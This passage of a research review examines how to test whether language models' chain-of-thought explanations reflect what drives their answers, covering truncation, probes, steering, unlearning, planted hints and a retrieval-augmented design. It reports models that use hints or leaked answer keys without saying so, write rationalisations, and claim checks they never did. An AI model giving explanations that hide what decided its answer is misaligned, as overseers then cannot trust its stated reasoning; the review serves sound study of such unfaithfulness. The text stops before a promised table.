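In another test, Garcia kept the correct steps and changed only the answer sentence, so that it stated a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-3B repeated the wrong answer 63% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter version did so every time. The 3-billion-parameter model's rate was similar (69%) when it had written the steps itself. The 32-billion-parameter version repeated the wrong answer only 1% of the time, so such copying may matter little for larger models, though Garcia tested none above that size.

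Garcia also ran a truncation test to see whether the models had their answers before they wrote the steps. Qwen 2.5-3B wrote its own reasoning for 200 problems and had to answer after each step. It got 1.5% right from the question alone, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the complete chain. Of the problems it eventually solved, it could already answer 3.5% correctly after the first step. The figure for the 7-billion-parameter version was 4.1%.

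Garcia concludes that these models calculate step by step while they write a chain, but mostly copy the stated answer when they are given a finished one. These findings are compatible because a model that is still writing has no answer sentence to copy, so it has to use the earlier steps to produce one. Once that sentence exists, copying it takes less work than repeating the calculation.

The figures of 3.5% and 4.1% cover only the first step. After three steps, Qwen 2.5-3B got about half as many problems right as it did with the complete chain, so it could often answer correctly well before the end. The test also counts only correct answers, so it misses early wrong ones.

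In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) found that answer statements matter much less. They altered finished chains of thought in various ways and gave them to models. Removing every sentence that declared an answer did not significantly change accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and lowered it by about half a percentage point on a third. When they removed more and more text from the end, accuracy fell steadily, with no sudden drop when the conclusion was removed.

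Much of the apparent disagreement arises because Garcia changed the answer sentence to a wrong one, while Wang and Wei removed it. A model can copy the answer when it is stated and work it out from the steps when it isn't. Qwen 2.5-3B did this in Garcia's experiment, where it still got 96% right without the answer sentence.

The type of task may explain some of the remaining difference. Wang and Wei removed answer statements only from multiple-choice questions, where reasoning that compares the options can point to one of them without a concluding sentence. In Garcia's maths tests, replacing the stated answer with a neutral sentence sometimes lowered scores a lot. Qwen 2.5-7B's score on the school problems fell from 61% to 27%, but the newer Qwen3-8B's score barely fell. The neutral sentence may also have disrupted some models' answers, since an earlier version of it made Qwen 2.5-7B put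 a minus sign in front of most of its answers.

Copying also happens outside maths. When Garcia used commonsense questions with answers in words, a model followed a wrong final answer 76% of the time. The format of the text therefore seems to explain copying better than the task does, while the task and the model affect how often the model keeps its answer when the final statement is missing. To test this, researchers could run the same models on maths and commonsense questions, removing the answer statement in one version of each chain and falsifying it in another.

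Wang and Wei's other results make a late answer harder to interpret. One model answered 50% of a set of exam questions correctly without reasoning and 84% with it. It still got 83.5% right when they shuffled the sentences of the reasoning, and 70% when they shuffled all the words. Encyclopedia passages on the same topic hardly helped, so the benefit came from something specific to the reasoning text, but it depended little on the order of the argument. A match rate that climbs smoothly may therefore mean that useful words are accumulating, even if the model isn't following the argument a reader sees.

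### When the measurement changes the mechanism

Tests that alter the text assume that the model will treat the altered version as it treated the original, but Kang and colleagues found that it doesn't always do so. They had GPT-OSS 20B add three-digit numbers in written steps and changed one digit at a time. For example, they changed "511 + 30" to "611 + 30" and checked whether the model wrote 641 instead of 541. Averaged over five steps in the chain, the model's next number reflected the change only 39% of the time.

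When they let the model continue freely, it often recovered from the error. In 60 continuations they labelled by hand, it openly corrected the error 73% of the time. In another 13%, it gave the right answer without acknowledging that the written steps led elsewhere. For 148 + 753, for instance, the written steps led to 601, but the model answered 901. It carried the error through to the final answer in only 3% of cases, and the table at the start of this section shows one of them.

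Kang and colleagues suspected that the model had detected the error and stopped relying on the altered number, though a researcher might conclude that the model makes little use of its written sums. To test their explanation, they fixed the model's attention at one of the steps so that it couldn't shift weight away from the altered number.

| Attention at the altered step | Next number follows the altered digit |
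|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Copied from other runs with an altered digit | 14.7% |
| Copied from runs with no altered digit | 73.3% |

The model used the written number about three and a half times as often when researchers copied in the attention pattern from an undisturbed run. The step may therefore matter a great deal in normal use but appear unimportant because the researchers changed it. This evidence comes from one step of an easy task, and most of the other steps showed a weaker effect. Copying attention patterns between runs is also an intervention, so the resulting 73.3% doesn't directly measure what the model does when nobody interferes.

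Kang and colleagues did not test truncation. Truncation has an advantage over inserting errors because it leaves the remaining text as the model wrote it, with no false number for the model to disregard. But the model has to answer at a point where it would normally keep writing, which may change how it uses the text. Steering a model's activations towards a different answer, as Cox and colleagues did, carries a similar risk.

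### When the model already favours an answer

How much a model depends on its reasoning also varies from question to question, according to how sure it was beforehand. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied this in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took the probabilities that a model gave to the options without reasoning as its prior belief, and measured the strength of that belief by entropy:

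*H* = −(1 / log *n*) × Σ *P*(*A*ᵢ) log *P*(*A*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of options and *P*(*A*ᵢ) is the probability of option *i*. An entropy of 0 means the model is certain, and 1 means it gives every option the same probability. With four options, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of about 0.12, which indicates a strong belief. Probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give about 0.92.

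They then separated two questions that truncation studies often merge: whether the model's answer stayed the same after reasoning, and whether the answer matched what the reasoning supported. To determine the second, they had four other language models read the text and vote. They treated a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer as unfaithfulness.

Answers mostly stayed the same when the prior belief was strong, but mismatches between the reasoning and the answer were more common when it was weak. If an unchanged answer were a sign of unfaithfulness, mismatches should have been more common when the belief was strong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different measure. The model tended to be less certain of answers that scored as less faithful, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. The correlations were higher, from 0.48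 to 0.88, for the part of the score that measures how much the answer depends on steps other than the ones that should support it.

Wan and colleagues' measure of faithfulness can count a rationalisation as faithful. When a model strongly favours an answer, it may write reasoning to support that answer, so the two will agree. Consistent with this, they found that when a model's beliefs were strong, its reasoning was shorter, focused on the favoured option and gave fewer reasons to reject the others.

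To separate the effect of a model's prior belief from the effect of the text, one experiment gave models reasoning that another model had written in support of a different answer. When Mistral-7B read such reasoning on commonsense questions, it adopted the other answer 83% of the time if its own belief was weak, and 51% of the time if it was strong. The effect of the same text can therefore depend on how strongly the model already believed its own answer. An average over all questions mixes these cases, and two tasks can have different match rates just because the model has stronger prior beliefs on one of them.

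### Controls for a truncation study

For studies that insert errors into a chain of thought, Garcia recommends testing the model without any reasoning, recording where the chain states the answer, and testing every part of the chain. A truncation study needs versions of these controls and several others.

1. Compare accuracy at each checkpoint with accuracy from the empty prefix. If the model does worse with partial reasoning than with none, some of the mismatches are probably due to the interruption.
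2. Sample several answers at every checkpoint, including the last. If two answers drawn from the complete chain agree only 90% of the time, a 90% match rate at an earlier checkpoint is as high as anyone should expect. Nguyen and colleagues drew eight answers per position.
3. Stop the model in at least two ways, for example with the end-of-thinking marker alone and with the marker followed by the start of an answer. Report answers that contain further reasoning separately.
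4. Find where each chain first states its final answer and report the match rate for prefixes that end before that point. If the chain repeats the answer or hints at it earlier, test a version with those statements removed.
5. Shuffle the sentences in each prefix, and separately replace the prefix with a passage of similar length on the same topic. If the shuffled version works as well as the original, the answer depends on what the text contains but not on the order of the argument.
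6. Group the questions by the strength of the model's prior belief. A comparison between models or tasks should use questions on which those beliefs are about equally strong.
7. Check whether the prompt gives the answer away, as an answer key or a retrieved passage might. A model can draw on such material at every checkpoint, which makes its reasoning look unnecessary.

These controls let researchers say more confidently how much an answer depends on the text, but they don't test whether the stated reasons are the real ones. To test that, researchers also need questions where they know what influenced the answer. For example, they can plant a hint and confirm that the answer changes when they remove it.

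## How other tests of faithfulness compare

Lanham and colleagues used truncation as one of several tests, each meant to rule out one way an explanation can be unfaithful. Later researchers added tests that change the model's activations or weights instead of its text, and tests that insert something into the prompt to influence the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it.

### Adding mistakes and rewording

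Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model follows its chain of thought by having a second model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake. The original model then continued from that sentence and gave an answer. In the question about the Huhulians, the second model changed the share of television owners with at least four televisions from 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and picked 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest option, although the correct answer, 7.2%, is slightly closer.

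Inserting a mistake into the reasoning can catch a model that benefits from writing more text but ignores what the text says. Such a model would change its answer late in a truncation test, as if it depended on the reasoning, but the inserted mistake would leave its answer unchanged.

When mistakes were added to the reasoning, the eight tasks ranked in the same order as under truncation, except that HellaSwag and MMLU swapped places. Every area over the curve was higher, rising from 0.44 to 0.52 on the algebra problems and from 0.02 to 0.07 on the easiest science questions. A model that doesn't need its reasoning may still be misled by a mistake in it, because a mistake pushes the model towards a different answer, while a cut only removes text. Some of the increase may also be noise, because the model wrote a new continuation after each mistake, and its answer could have changed even if the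 sentence had been left alone. Regenerating from the unaltered sentence would show how often that happens.

Neither test would reveal a model that hides information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues therefore had another model reword the first part of each chain without seeing the question, which made it less likely to steer the text towards the right answer. The original model then finished the chain. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks, which suggests that the reasoning's usefulness did not depend on its exact wording. The algebra problems provide the strongest evidence because reasoning raised accuracy most there. On the other tasks, reasoning helped so little that accuracy would have fallen only slightly even if the rewording had removed hidden information.

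### Replacing the text with filler

A model might also use the extra tokens for computation that it never writes down. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the whole chain of thought with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for that question. The dots did not improve accuracy on any task, and on two tasks long rows slightly lowered it. The researchers concluded that extra computation alone did not explain why reasoning helped.

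That conclusion no longer holds for every model. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave short factual questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model whose reasoning users can switch on or off. The model had to answer from memory, and they replaced its chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

| Questions | Accuracy with reasoning off | Accuracy with meaningless filler |
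|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% |

The model might perform better in reasoning mode regardless of how long the text is. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues compared repeating the filler phrase with using it only once. Repeating it worked better, so the length itself helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

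Filler never did as well as real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning mattered too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had recalled in its chain of thought, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. This list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, which they measured by how often at least one of many sampled answers was correct. Recalling related facts seems to make the correct answer easier to retrieve, even when it doesn't follow logically from them.

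Training models to reason may explain why filler helped Gemini and not the older model, but the tasks also differed. Lanham and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and Gekhman and colleagues used open questions about obscure facts. For truncation tests, the result means that a longer prefix can help through both its content and the extra computation it allows. Researchers can separate these effects by replacing each prefix with filler of the same length. If the model reaches its final answer as often with filler as with the original prefix, the explanation probably leaves out some of the reasoning.

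### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Forcing an answer shows what a model can answer at that point, but not whether it had already worked out that answer. Cox and colleagues looked for the answer in the model's activations at the last token before the chain of thought. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks with two possible answers each.

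Their probe is simple. They took 500 training questions, averaged the activations for those the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the average for those it answered "no":

*w* = *μ*_yes − *μ*_no

The closer the activations for a new question point in the direction of *w*, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The probe's performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

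Cox and colleagues also ran two text-based tests on questions that the models had answered correctly. In one, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and in the other, with a subtly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The table shows the range of results across the five models.

| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by reversing the reasoning |
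|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the anachronisms task, the answer could be read almost perfectly in advance, and the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach it. But they usually changed their answer when the reasoning pointed the other way, so an answer that is available early can still be overturned. A researcher who ran only the reversal test would conclude that these answers depended heavily on the reasoning.

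The results for logical deduction are harder to reconcile. The probe did worst on this task, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out the answer while writing. But removing the reasoning changed at most a fifth of the answers, and for two models it changed none. The models may not yet have solved these problems at the point where the probe was applied, but may have been able to solve them when they had to answer. The worked examples with full reasoning, which remained in the prompt, may also have helped. Each percentage in the last two columns is based on only 50 questions per model.

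### Pushing the model towards the other answer

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To test whether the information the probe picked up influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of *w* to the activations at every token the model wrote, to push the model towards the answer it had not given. For comparison, they added vectors of the same size in random directions at right angles to *w*.

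Random pushes also changed many answers. The share changed levelled off at around 50%, as expected if a model were guessing between two options. Pushing along *w* changed more answers than random pushes in every pairing of model and task. The gap was widest for the two largest models, mainly because random pushes changed fewer of their answers.

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check the explanations that accompanied the changed answers. In a sample of 200, it sorted them as follows:

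| Premises | Does the answer follow? | Number of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is false | No | 108 |
| At least one is false | Yes | 47 |
| All are true | No | 40 |
| All are true | Yes | 5 |

The 47 explanations in the second row resemble rationalisations, because they use a false premise to support the new answer. One model that Cox and colleagues had pushed towards "yes" defended "telling on people" as whistleblowing. The 40 in the third row are easier for a reader to catch. One stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called that same claim implausible.

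The abstract highlights these two patterns, but the explanations were most often both false and illogical. Such explanations became more common as the push grew stronger, so many of them probably reflect damage to the model rather than an attempt to justify an answer it had already settled on. When GPT-5-mini classified the same 200 explanations again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have directly affected the choice of "yes" or "no" without changing anything the model had decided before it began to reason. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the answer phrase. Their experiment shows that the direction they found can change answers, but not that the model normally relies on it.

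With GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, however, the probe exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task pushing along *w* changed hardly more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models rely more on what they write, though their method may be too weak to steer such a model. If they are right, GPT-OSS 20B has an early answer to the anachronism questions that has little effect on its final one. Truncation would detect the early answer but wouldn't show how small its effect is.

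### Erasing a step from the weights

A model can still use a fact after it is cut from the chain of thought, because the fact is also stored in the model's parameters. For example, a model may not need the sentence "copper conducts electricity" in its explanation to answer correctly. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore argue that tests which change only the text can't show whether an explanation matches what the model uses internally. Their method, FUR, tries to remove the fact from the parameters.

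FUR works on one sentence at a time. It retrains a small part of the network, where earlier research suggests that models store facts, to make the content words of that sentence less likely. The altered model then answers the question without a chain of thought. FUR counts the explanation as faithful if erasing any one of its sentences changes the answer:

faithful if *y* ≠ *y*⁽ⁱ⁾ for at least one sentence *i*

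where *y* is the original answer and *y*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the answer after erasing sentence *i*. A second score records how much the probability of the original answer falls, which identifies the sentences that matter most.

Tutek and colleagues tested four open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters on science, sports and general-knowledge questions. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning. Truncating the reasoning to nothing would show no dependence on the text in any of these cases, but erasing a sentence changed the answer in 22% to 71% of them, depending on the model and task. Many explanations that look post-hoc may therefore state facts that the model used internally to reach its answer.

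For comparison, they also added mistakes to the same chains of thought. FUR changed more answers than the mistakes did in 12 of the 16 pairings of model and task. On OpenBookQA, for instance, FUR changed 44% of Llama 3 8B's answers, while the mistakes changed 18%.

Some of the answer changes FUR produces are probably side effects. Erasing one sentence also changed 0.5% to 5% of answers to other questions from the same dataset. If each erasure changed 4% of answers and these changes were independent, erasing each sentence of a five-sentence chain in turn would change about 18% of answers at least once. The models' general exam scores hardly moved, which rules out widespread damage but not these smaller effects.

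Sentences that state the conclusion are another problem. In one example from Tutek and colleagues, erasing the sentence that gave the answer lowered that answer's probability, as did erasing two sentences of background information. The drop from erasing the answer sentence is weak evidence about whether the model used the reasons for its answer. A fairer score would leave out sentences that state the conclusion.

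FUR can also miss faithful explanations. A model may store two facts that each support the answer, so erasing one leaves the answer unchanged. Tutek and colleagues therefore regard their rates as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided the changes in answers come from the intended erasure.

People also rated how well individual sentences supported the model's answer. Their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of erasing those sentences. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people cannot judge faithfulness by how convincing an explanation is.

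### Planting a cause in the prompt

None of these methods starts from a known cause of the answer. Researchers can supply one by planting a cue, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues did with a professor's supposed opinion. When the cue changes the answer, they can check whether the explanation omits it, which truncation cannot detect.

An early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). As Lanham and colleagues describe it, the prompt contained worked examples that biased the model towards a particular answer. The model gave that answer but explained it with other reasons, never mentioning the bias.

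Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this approach to reasoning models in 2025 by hiding hints in the prompt. Later papers report that the models often used a hint without saying so, but give different figures. Cox and colleagues write that models revealed their use of the hints in less than 20% of samples, while *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some types of hint.

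The result depends on which text the researcher reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword search that found acknowledgment of a hint in 87.5% of reasoning texts, but in only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. A study that reads only the answers could therefore find much less acknowledgment than one that reads the full reasoning. Keywords are a crude measure, though, since a text can mention a hint without acknowledging that the model followed it.

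In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie put the correct answer in the prompt as if it were the user's guess. They tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on science, arithmetic and yes/no questions. For each model, they took 30 cases in which the model answered wrongly without the guess and correctly with it. One author then read all 180 explanations.

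Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the explanations did not mention the guess, and 37% to 59% of those were logically valid. Across all six models, 173 explanations left out the guess, and about half of those were valid. A reader would find nothing wrong with the valid explanations and would expect the model to solve the problem without help, which it had just failed to do.

However, the guess may not have supplied the answer in every case. Without it, all six models did worse than random guessing on the yes/no questions, scoring below 50%, and one scored 10%. Many responses therefore probably failed for another reason, such as a missing or badly formatted answer. If the guess only led a model to state its answer properly, a valid explanation that left out the guess could still be accurate. Planting a wrong guess in the same words would help separate these effects.

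Richards and colleagues chose cases in which the guess had changed the answer, so their percentages apply only to those cases. They do not claim to know how often models omit a decisive cause in ordinary use.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily unfaithful. If they are right, the omission rate doesn't measure how often explanations are unfaithful. Their argument is weaker when the omitted cause decided the answer. They add that searching for particular words can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning.

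### Contradictory answers without a planted cause

Planted hints are artificial, and a model that uses one without mentioning it might never encounter anything like it in normal use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. If a model answers "no" to both, at least one answer is wrong, and something other than a consistent comparison must have influenced that answer.

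For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In one response, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered "no" again, on the grounds that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

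Truncation would probably miss this, because each explanation looks coherent on its own and the answer might well depend on every step. The problem appears only when someone compares the two explanations.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions and sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" across similar questions, and the correct answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean.

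| Model | Share of pairs counted as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with brief thinking | 0.04% |

Earlier versions of the paper reported rates from 3.2% to 19.6%. The rates fell after Arcuschin and colleagues removed more questions with several reasonable interpretations. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are ambiguous. This ambiguity has little effect on GPT-4o mini's rate, but it could explain much of the rate for the models that score lowest.

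Refusals also affect the results, because a model can't contradict itself when it declines to answer. With a small thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear answer at least once on 27% of the questions. With a much larger budget, that figure fell to 6.5% and the share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. For some of these questions, the model used the longer chain of thought to make up reasons for an answer it had declined to give after the shorter one.

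A contradiction doesn't prove that the model chose its answer before reasoning. Changing the order of the names might change which facts the model recalls, and the stated reasoning could still produce each answer. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs had inconsistent facts but no change of argument, which fits this explanation. Another 18% used the same facts but different arguments, which inconsistent recall cannot explain.

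Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for illogical shortcuts in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university maths competition. In one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every *n* for which an equation has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every larger *n*, though the text contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the model identified the step as invalid. Reasoning models from three developers took fewer such shortcuts than the same developers' ordinary models.

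### Comparing the tests with human labels

All these results describe groups of cases, but a user usually wants to know whether one particular explanation is faithful. The benchmark by Shen and colleagues compares several detectors on individual chains of thought, using labels from their two expert annotators. The table shows each detector's F1 score for detecting unfaithful explanations, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over four models and four sets of questions.

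| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Language model judging the whole explanation | 62 |
| Language model judging each step | 55 |
| Added mistakes | 45 |
| Truncation | 41 |
| Paraphrasing | 40 |
| Removing steps | 36 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 34 |
| Random guessing | 32 |

Truncation beat random guessing in 13 of the 16 combinations, but usually not by much. It did best on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to hard biology questions, with an F1 of 63, and worst on GPT-4o mini's answers to algebra problems, with an F1 of 11. About a third of the chains in the whole dataset were unfaithful, so a detector that labeled every chain unfaithful would have an F1 of about 50. By this measure, truncation is a poor way to judge a single explanation.

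The annotators looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided arguments. A language model can look for the same signs, so the ranking does not show that language models are the best judges of faithfulness. If a model reliably reaches its answer early and then writes a careful derivation, truncation will flag the explanation as unfaithful, but the annotators will probably approve it. Their labels cannot be used to decide which judgment is right.

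Shen and colleagues conclude that methods based on token probabilities perform worst. They could run these methods only on the two open models, and the scores varied widely. One of them, answer tracing, averaged 47 on those models, compared with 45 for truncation, so the conclusion doesn't hold for both token-probability methods.

The labels also differ from truncation results in how they vary with difficulty. Annotators marked 18% of explanations as unfaithful on easy logic questions and 38% on hard ones, while in truncation studies, models tend to depend more on their reasoning when questions are harder. Both can be true, since a model that struggles may rely heavily on its text while also skipping steps or contradicting itself. Whether the skipped steps make the explanation unfaithful depends on whether the model did them internally, which neither method can determine.

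### Where the tests agree and clash

Most of the disagreements below arise because the tests measure different things. An answer can depend on the written reasoning, on the facts stated in it, on an unmentioned cue, or on all three. The results for filler are the closest to a direct contradiction, but they come from different models and tasks.

| Question | Truncation | Other tests | Relationship |
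|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks depend most on the text? | Algebra and logic most, easy science least | Added mistakes give almost the same order | Agree |
| Is the answer available before the reasoning? | Often on recall questions, less often when several steps are needed | The probe used by Cox and colleagues does well on three tasks and worse on logical deduction | Mostly agree |
| If the answer is the same without reasoning, is the explanation irrelevant? | The explanation looks post-hoc | Tutek and colleagues changed 22–71% of such answers by erasing a stated step | Clash, though side effects explain some changes |
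| Do extra tokens help regardless of content? | Cannot separate content from length | No gain for Lanham and colleagues, but a gain for Gekhman and colleagues | The two filler tests clash |
| Does the explanation mention what decided the answer? | Cannot tell | At least 90% of the explanations that Richards and colleagues read left out the planted guess | Truncation misses the failure |
| Are reasoning models more faithful? | Their answers changed about as often as those of instruction-tuned models | Arcuschin and colleagues found fewer contradictions and shortcuts | Different properties |
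| Are explanations of hard questions more faithful? | The answer depends more on the text | The annotators for Shen and colleagues marked more of them unfaithful | Clash only if dependence counts as faithfulness |

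## How the test must change when the model is given documents

Lanham and colleagues shortened the chain of thought but left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In their tests, the rest was little more than a question. In a RAG system, it also includes the retrieved passages, so the model can still use them when a researcher forces an answer, however little of the explanation remains.

This gives an early answer three possible sources:

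- **Parametric memory.** The model recalls the answer from training and would have given it without any passages.
- **Direct reading.** The model finds the answer in the passages and doesn't need the explanation to do so.
- **The prefix.** The text before the cut already contains the answer, or enough of the working to reach it.

Answering from memory and reading the answer directly from a document both produce a match rate that is high from the start. Only an answer from memory suggests that the model ignored the documents. Finding answers in passages is what a RAG system is for, and an explanation that points to the right passage may be accurate even if the model could have answered without writing it. If a passage states that a museum opened in 1987 and the question asks when it opened, a flat curve mostly shows that the answer was easy to look up.

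### An answer key in the prompt

The clearest demonstration of the problem is the tutoring study by Shen and colleagues (a different group from the one that compared detectors with human labels), which uses answer keys rather than retrieved passages. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, explain 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K under three prompts. The first contained only the problem. The second added a teacher's note with the correct answer and an instruction to treat the note as private and write as if deriving the answer from the problem. The third was the same as the second, except that the answer in the note was too high by one.

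They then forced answers at five points in each explanation and scored them with TRACE, which has a maximum of 0.900 here. They also forced an answer with no explanation.

The decisive step was context masking, which took the explanations the model had written with the correct key and replayed each prefix in a prompt that contained only the problem.

| Key when writing | Key when answering | Correct with no explanation | Correct after 10% | Correct after 100% | Median TRACE |
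|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.6% | 11.3% | 78.4% | 0.375 |
| Correct | Kept | 99.8% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 0.900 |
| Correct | Masked | 11.6% | 12.6% | 89.6% | 0.375 |

With the key kept, the curve mainly shows that the model could read the key, since it answered correctly 99.8% of the time with no explanation. Access to the key can therefore make the model appear to have no use for its explanations. Masking the key lowered accuracy after the first 10% of the explanation from 99.7% to 12.6%, close to the 11.3% for explanations the model wrote without a key. In 871 problems, the early answer was right with the key and wrong without it, and the reverse never happened.

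In one problem, Pamela uses an ounce of sunscreen per hour, spends four hours a day outside for eight days, and buys eight-ounce bottles, so she needs four bottles. With the key in the prompt, the model answered 4 at every checkpoint. When given the same text without the key, it answered 4 only after the complete explanation.

The key improved the finished explanations. The model's original answers were right 89.1% of the time with the correct key and 78.2% without one. This probably explains the small advantage that remained after masking, which averaged 0.021 in TRACE and appeared mostly near the end of the text. In the 746 problems where both explanations ended with the right answer, the difference was −0.009, and its confidence interval included zero.

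The model's final answers depended on the note. With wrong keys, accuracy fell to 61.3%, and 272 of the 387 wrong responses ended with the planted number. A key can therefore change the answer even when the opening of the explanation gives no sign of it. However, Shen and colleagues masked only the explanations written with correct keys and scored every forced answer against the correct one, so their results can't show how early the planted number could be recovered from the text in those 272 cases. Masking the explanations written with wrong keys and checking the forced answers for the planted number would show this.

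Even with the answer key in the prompt, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 91.9% as the model was given more of its explanation. In 80 problems, the model answered correctly after 10% of its explanation but wrongly after all of it. An explanation in a RAG system could likewise lead the model away from a correct passage, so the explanation can still affect the answer when the model has direct access to the source.

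These figures come from one small model and one kind of problem. The key was also a bare answer that the model was told to conceal, whereas retrieved passages are longer, may need combining, and usually come with instructions to cite them.

Wang and colleagues were right to keep the key, because they wanted to catch models that used a leaked answer. But masking is necessary when the claim is about the explanation. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) takes the same precaution in a different test, removing hints from the prompt before a probe reads the model's activations. Otherwise the probe could just detect the hint.

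### An influence that survives masking

In the tutoring study, the early text carried almost none of the key's information. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found a different pattern with misleading hints. They gave exam questions to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, along with a professor's supposed opinion in favour of a wrong option. For each of 40 questions on which the hint had worked, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied this chain into a prompt without the hint, one sentence at a time, and let the model continue 100 times from each point.

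The more sentences they moved, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. A post about this work, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, gives the example of a 30-sentence chain. The model might give the hinted answer 10% of the time with none of the sentences and 30% with the first eight.

The tasks may explain the difference. An argument about an exam question can favour one option through its choice of facts, while the first lines of a calculation look much the same whatever total the writer expects. Macar and colleagues also let the model continue reasoning, whereas Shen and colleagues forced an immediate answer. Some of the rise would occur with any chain that ends in the wrong answer, hinted or not, so isolating the hint's effect would require a comparison with unhinted chains that end in the same wrong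 answer.

A retrieved passage could influence an explanation in the same way, by affecting which facts the model mentions, even if the model never quotes it. So if the answer stays the same when the documents are masked, the explanation may be passing on their influence.

### A design for retrieved passages

A truncation test for RAG needs to vary the passages as well as the length of the explanation:

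1. Let the model write its explanation and answer with the original passages in the prompt.
2. Force an answer at every checkpoint with the passages kept.
3. Replay the same prefixes with the passages masked.
4. Replay them again with the passages replaced by versions that support another answer.
5. Ask the question several times with neither passages nor explanation, as a baseline for memory.

The baseline is the masked condition with an empty prefix. It should get extra samples because the other results depend on it. RAG prompts often include an instruction to answer only from the passages, and a model that follows it will refuse when there are none. The baseline prompt should therefore allow the model to answer from memory.

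Even then, the baseline can understate what the model remembers. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall facts that they almost never produce without it. A researcher should therefore also let the model write a new chain of thought without the passages. If the model reaches the same answer, that answer could have come from memory.

Replacing passages shows which source the model follows when the sources disagree. For a similar reason, Wang and colleagues regard swapping in a wrong hint as a stricter test than removing the hint. In the replaced condition, each forced answer should be classified as the original answer, the replacement answer or neither, because a plain match rate would combine the last two.

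### One question under each condition

The following example is invented. A user asks how many years after a bridge opened trams began to cross it. One passage gives 1931 as the opening year, and another gives 1958 as the year the trams started, so the answer is 27. In the replaced version, the trams started in 1964, so the answer is 33. With the original passages, the model writes three sentences:

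1. The first passage gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened.
2. The second passage gives 1958 as the year trams began to cross it.
3. 1958 − 1931 = 27, so the answer is 27 years.

The table shows the forced answers for three idealised models, each relying on a single source. A question mark means any answer other than 27 or 33.

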